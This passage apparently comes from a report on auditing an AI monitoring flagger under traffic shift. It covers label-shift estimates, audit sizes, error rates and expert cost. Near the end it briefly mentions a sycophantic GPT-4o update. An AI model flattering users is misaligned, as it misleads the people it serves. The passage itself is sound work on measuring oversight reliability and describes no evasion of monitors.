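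Coding conversations would be a good place to start, because hidden tests can provide a reference judgement that isn't shaped by the overseers' habits. The developer would write down the standard for a correct answer before the first audit and use the same standard for the second. At least three overseers would judge each case as part of their normal work, without knowing it was in a study.

For the first audit, the developer randomly samples both flagged and unflagged source traffic to estimate the source share and the flagger's two error rates. Under label shift, the developer can then calculate the change in α from the change in the flag rate and add it to the source share.

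With the running example's figures, 2,100 source audits would give an estimate of 3.0% for the new share, with a margin of about 0.6 points. A random source sample would need about 13,000 audits for a margin of half a point, because the developer would have to measure the false-flag rate directly. The 2,100-audit approach uses the known number of source conversations the flagger marked, so the developer only has to find out how many of those flags were right.

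Before the second audit begins, the developer should record the label-shift estimate, the covariate-shift estimate and the assumption that α hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found the equivalent of that last assumption hard to improve on. A second audit of 2,100 cases from the new traffic would have about an 80% chance of revealing a 1.1-point error in the label-shift estimate. The errors in the earlier examples were larger, at 4.5 points for the new legal mistakes and 2.1 points for the language learners.

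The second audit can also show why an estimate was wrong. For the legal mistakes, it would show that the flagger's hit rate had fallen from 70% to about 27%, and for the language learners, that the false-flag rate had risen from 3.0% to 4.4%. A cheaper test, in which the developer creates a shift by resampling the source audits, couldn't reveal either problem because both rates would stay the same by design.

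At twenty minutes per case, the two audits would take 1,400 hours of expert time, plus 12,600 judgements by overseers, and would test the method on only one change in traffic. The first audit could be reused for each change, so testing six changes, including a new model and a new group of users, would require auditing 14,700 cases.

The developer could also estimate α before a release by replaying recent conversations with the new model and auditing its replies. OpenAI had no such estimate when it decided to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The original users would never see the replayed replies, though, so other people would have to judge them, and those people might not make the same mistakes as the users.
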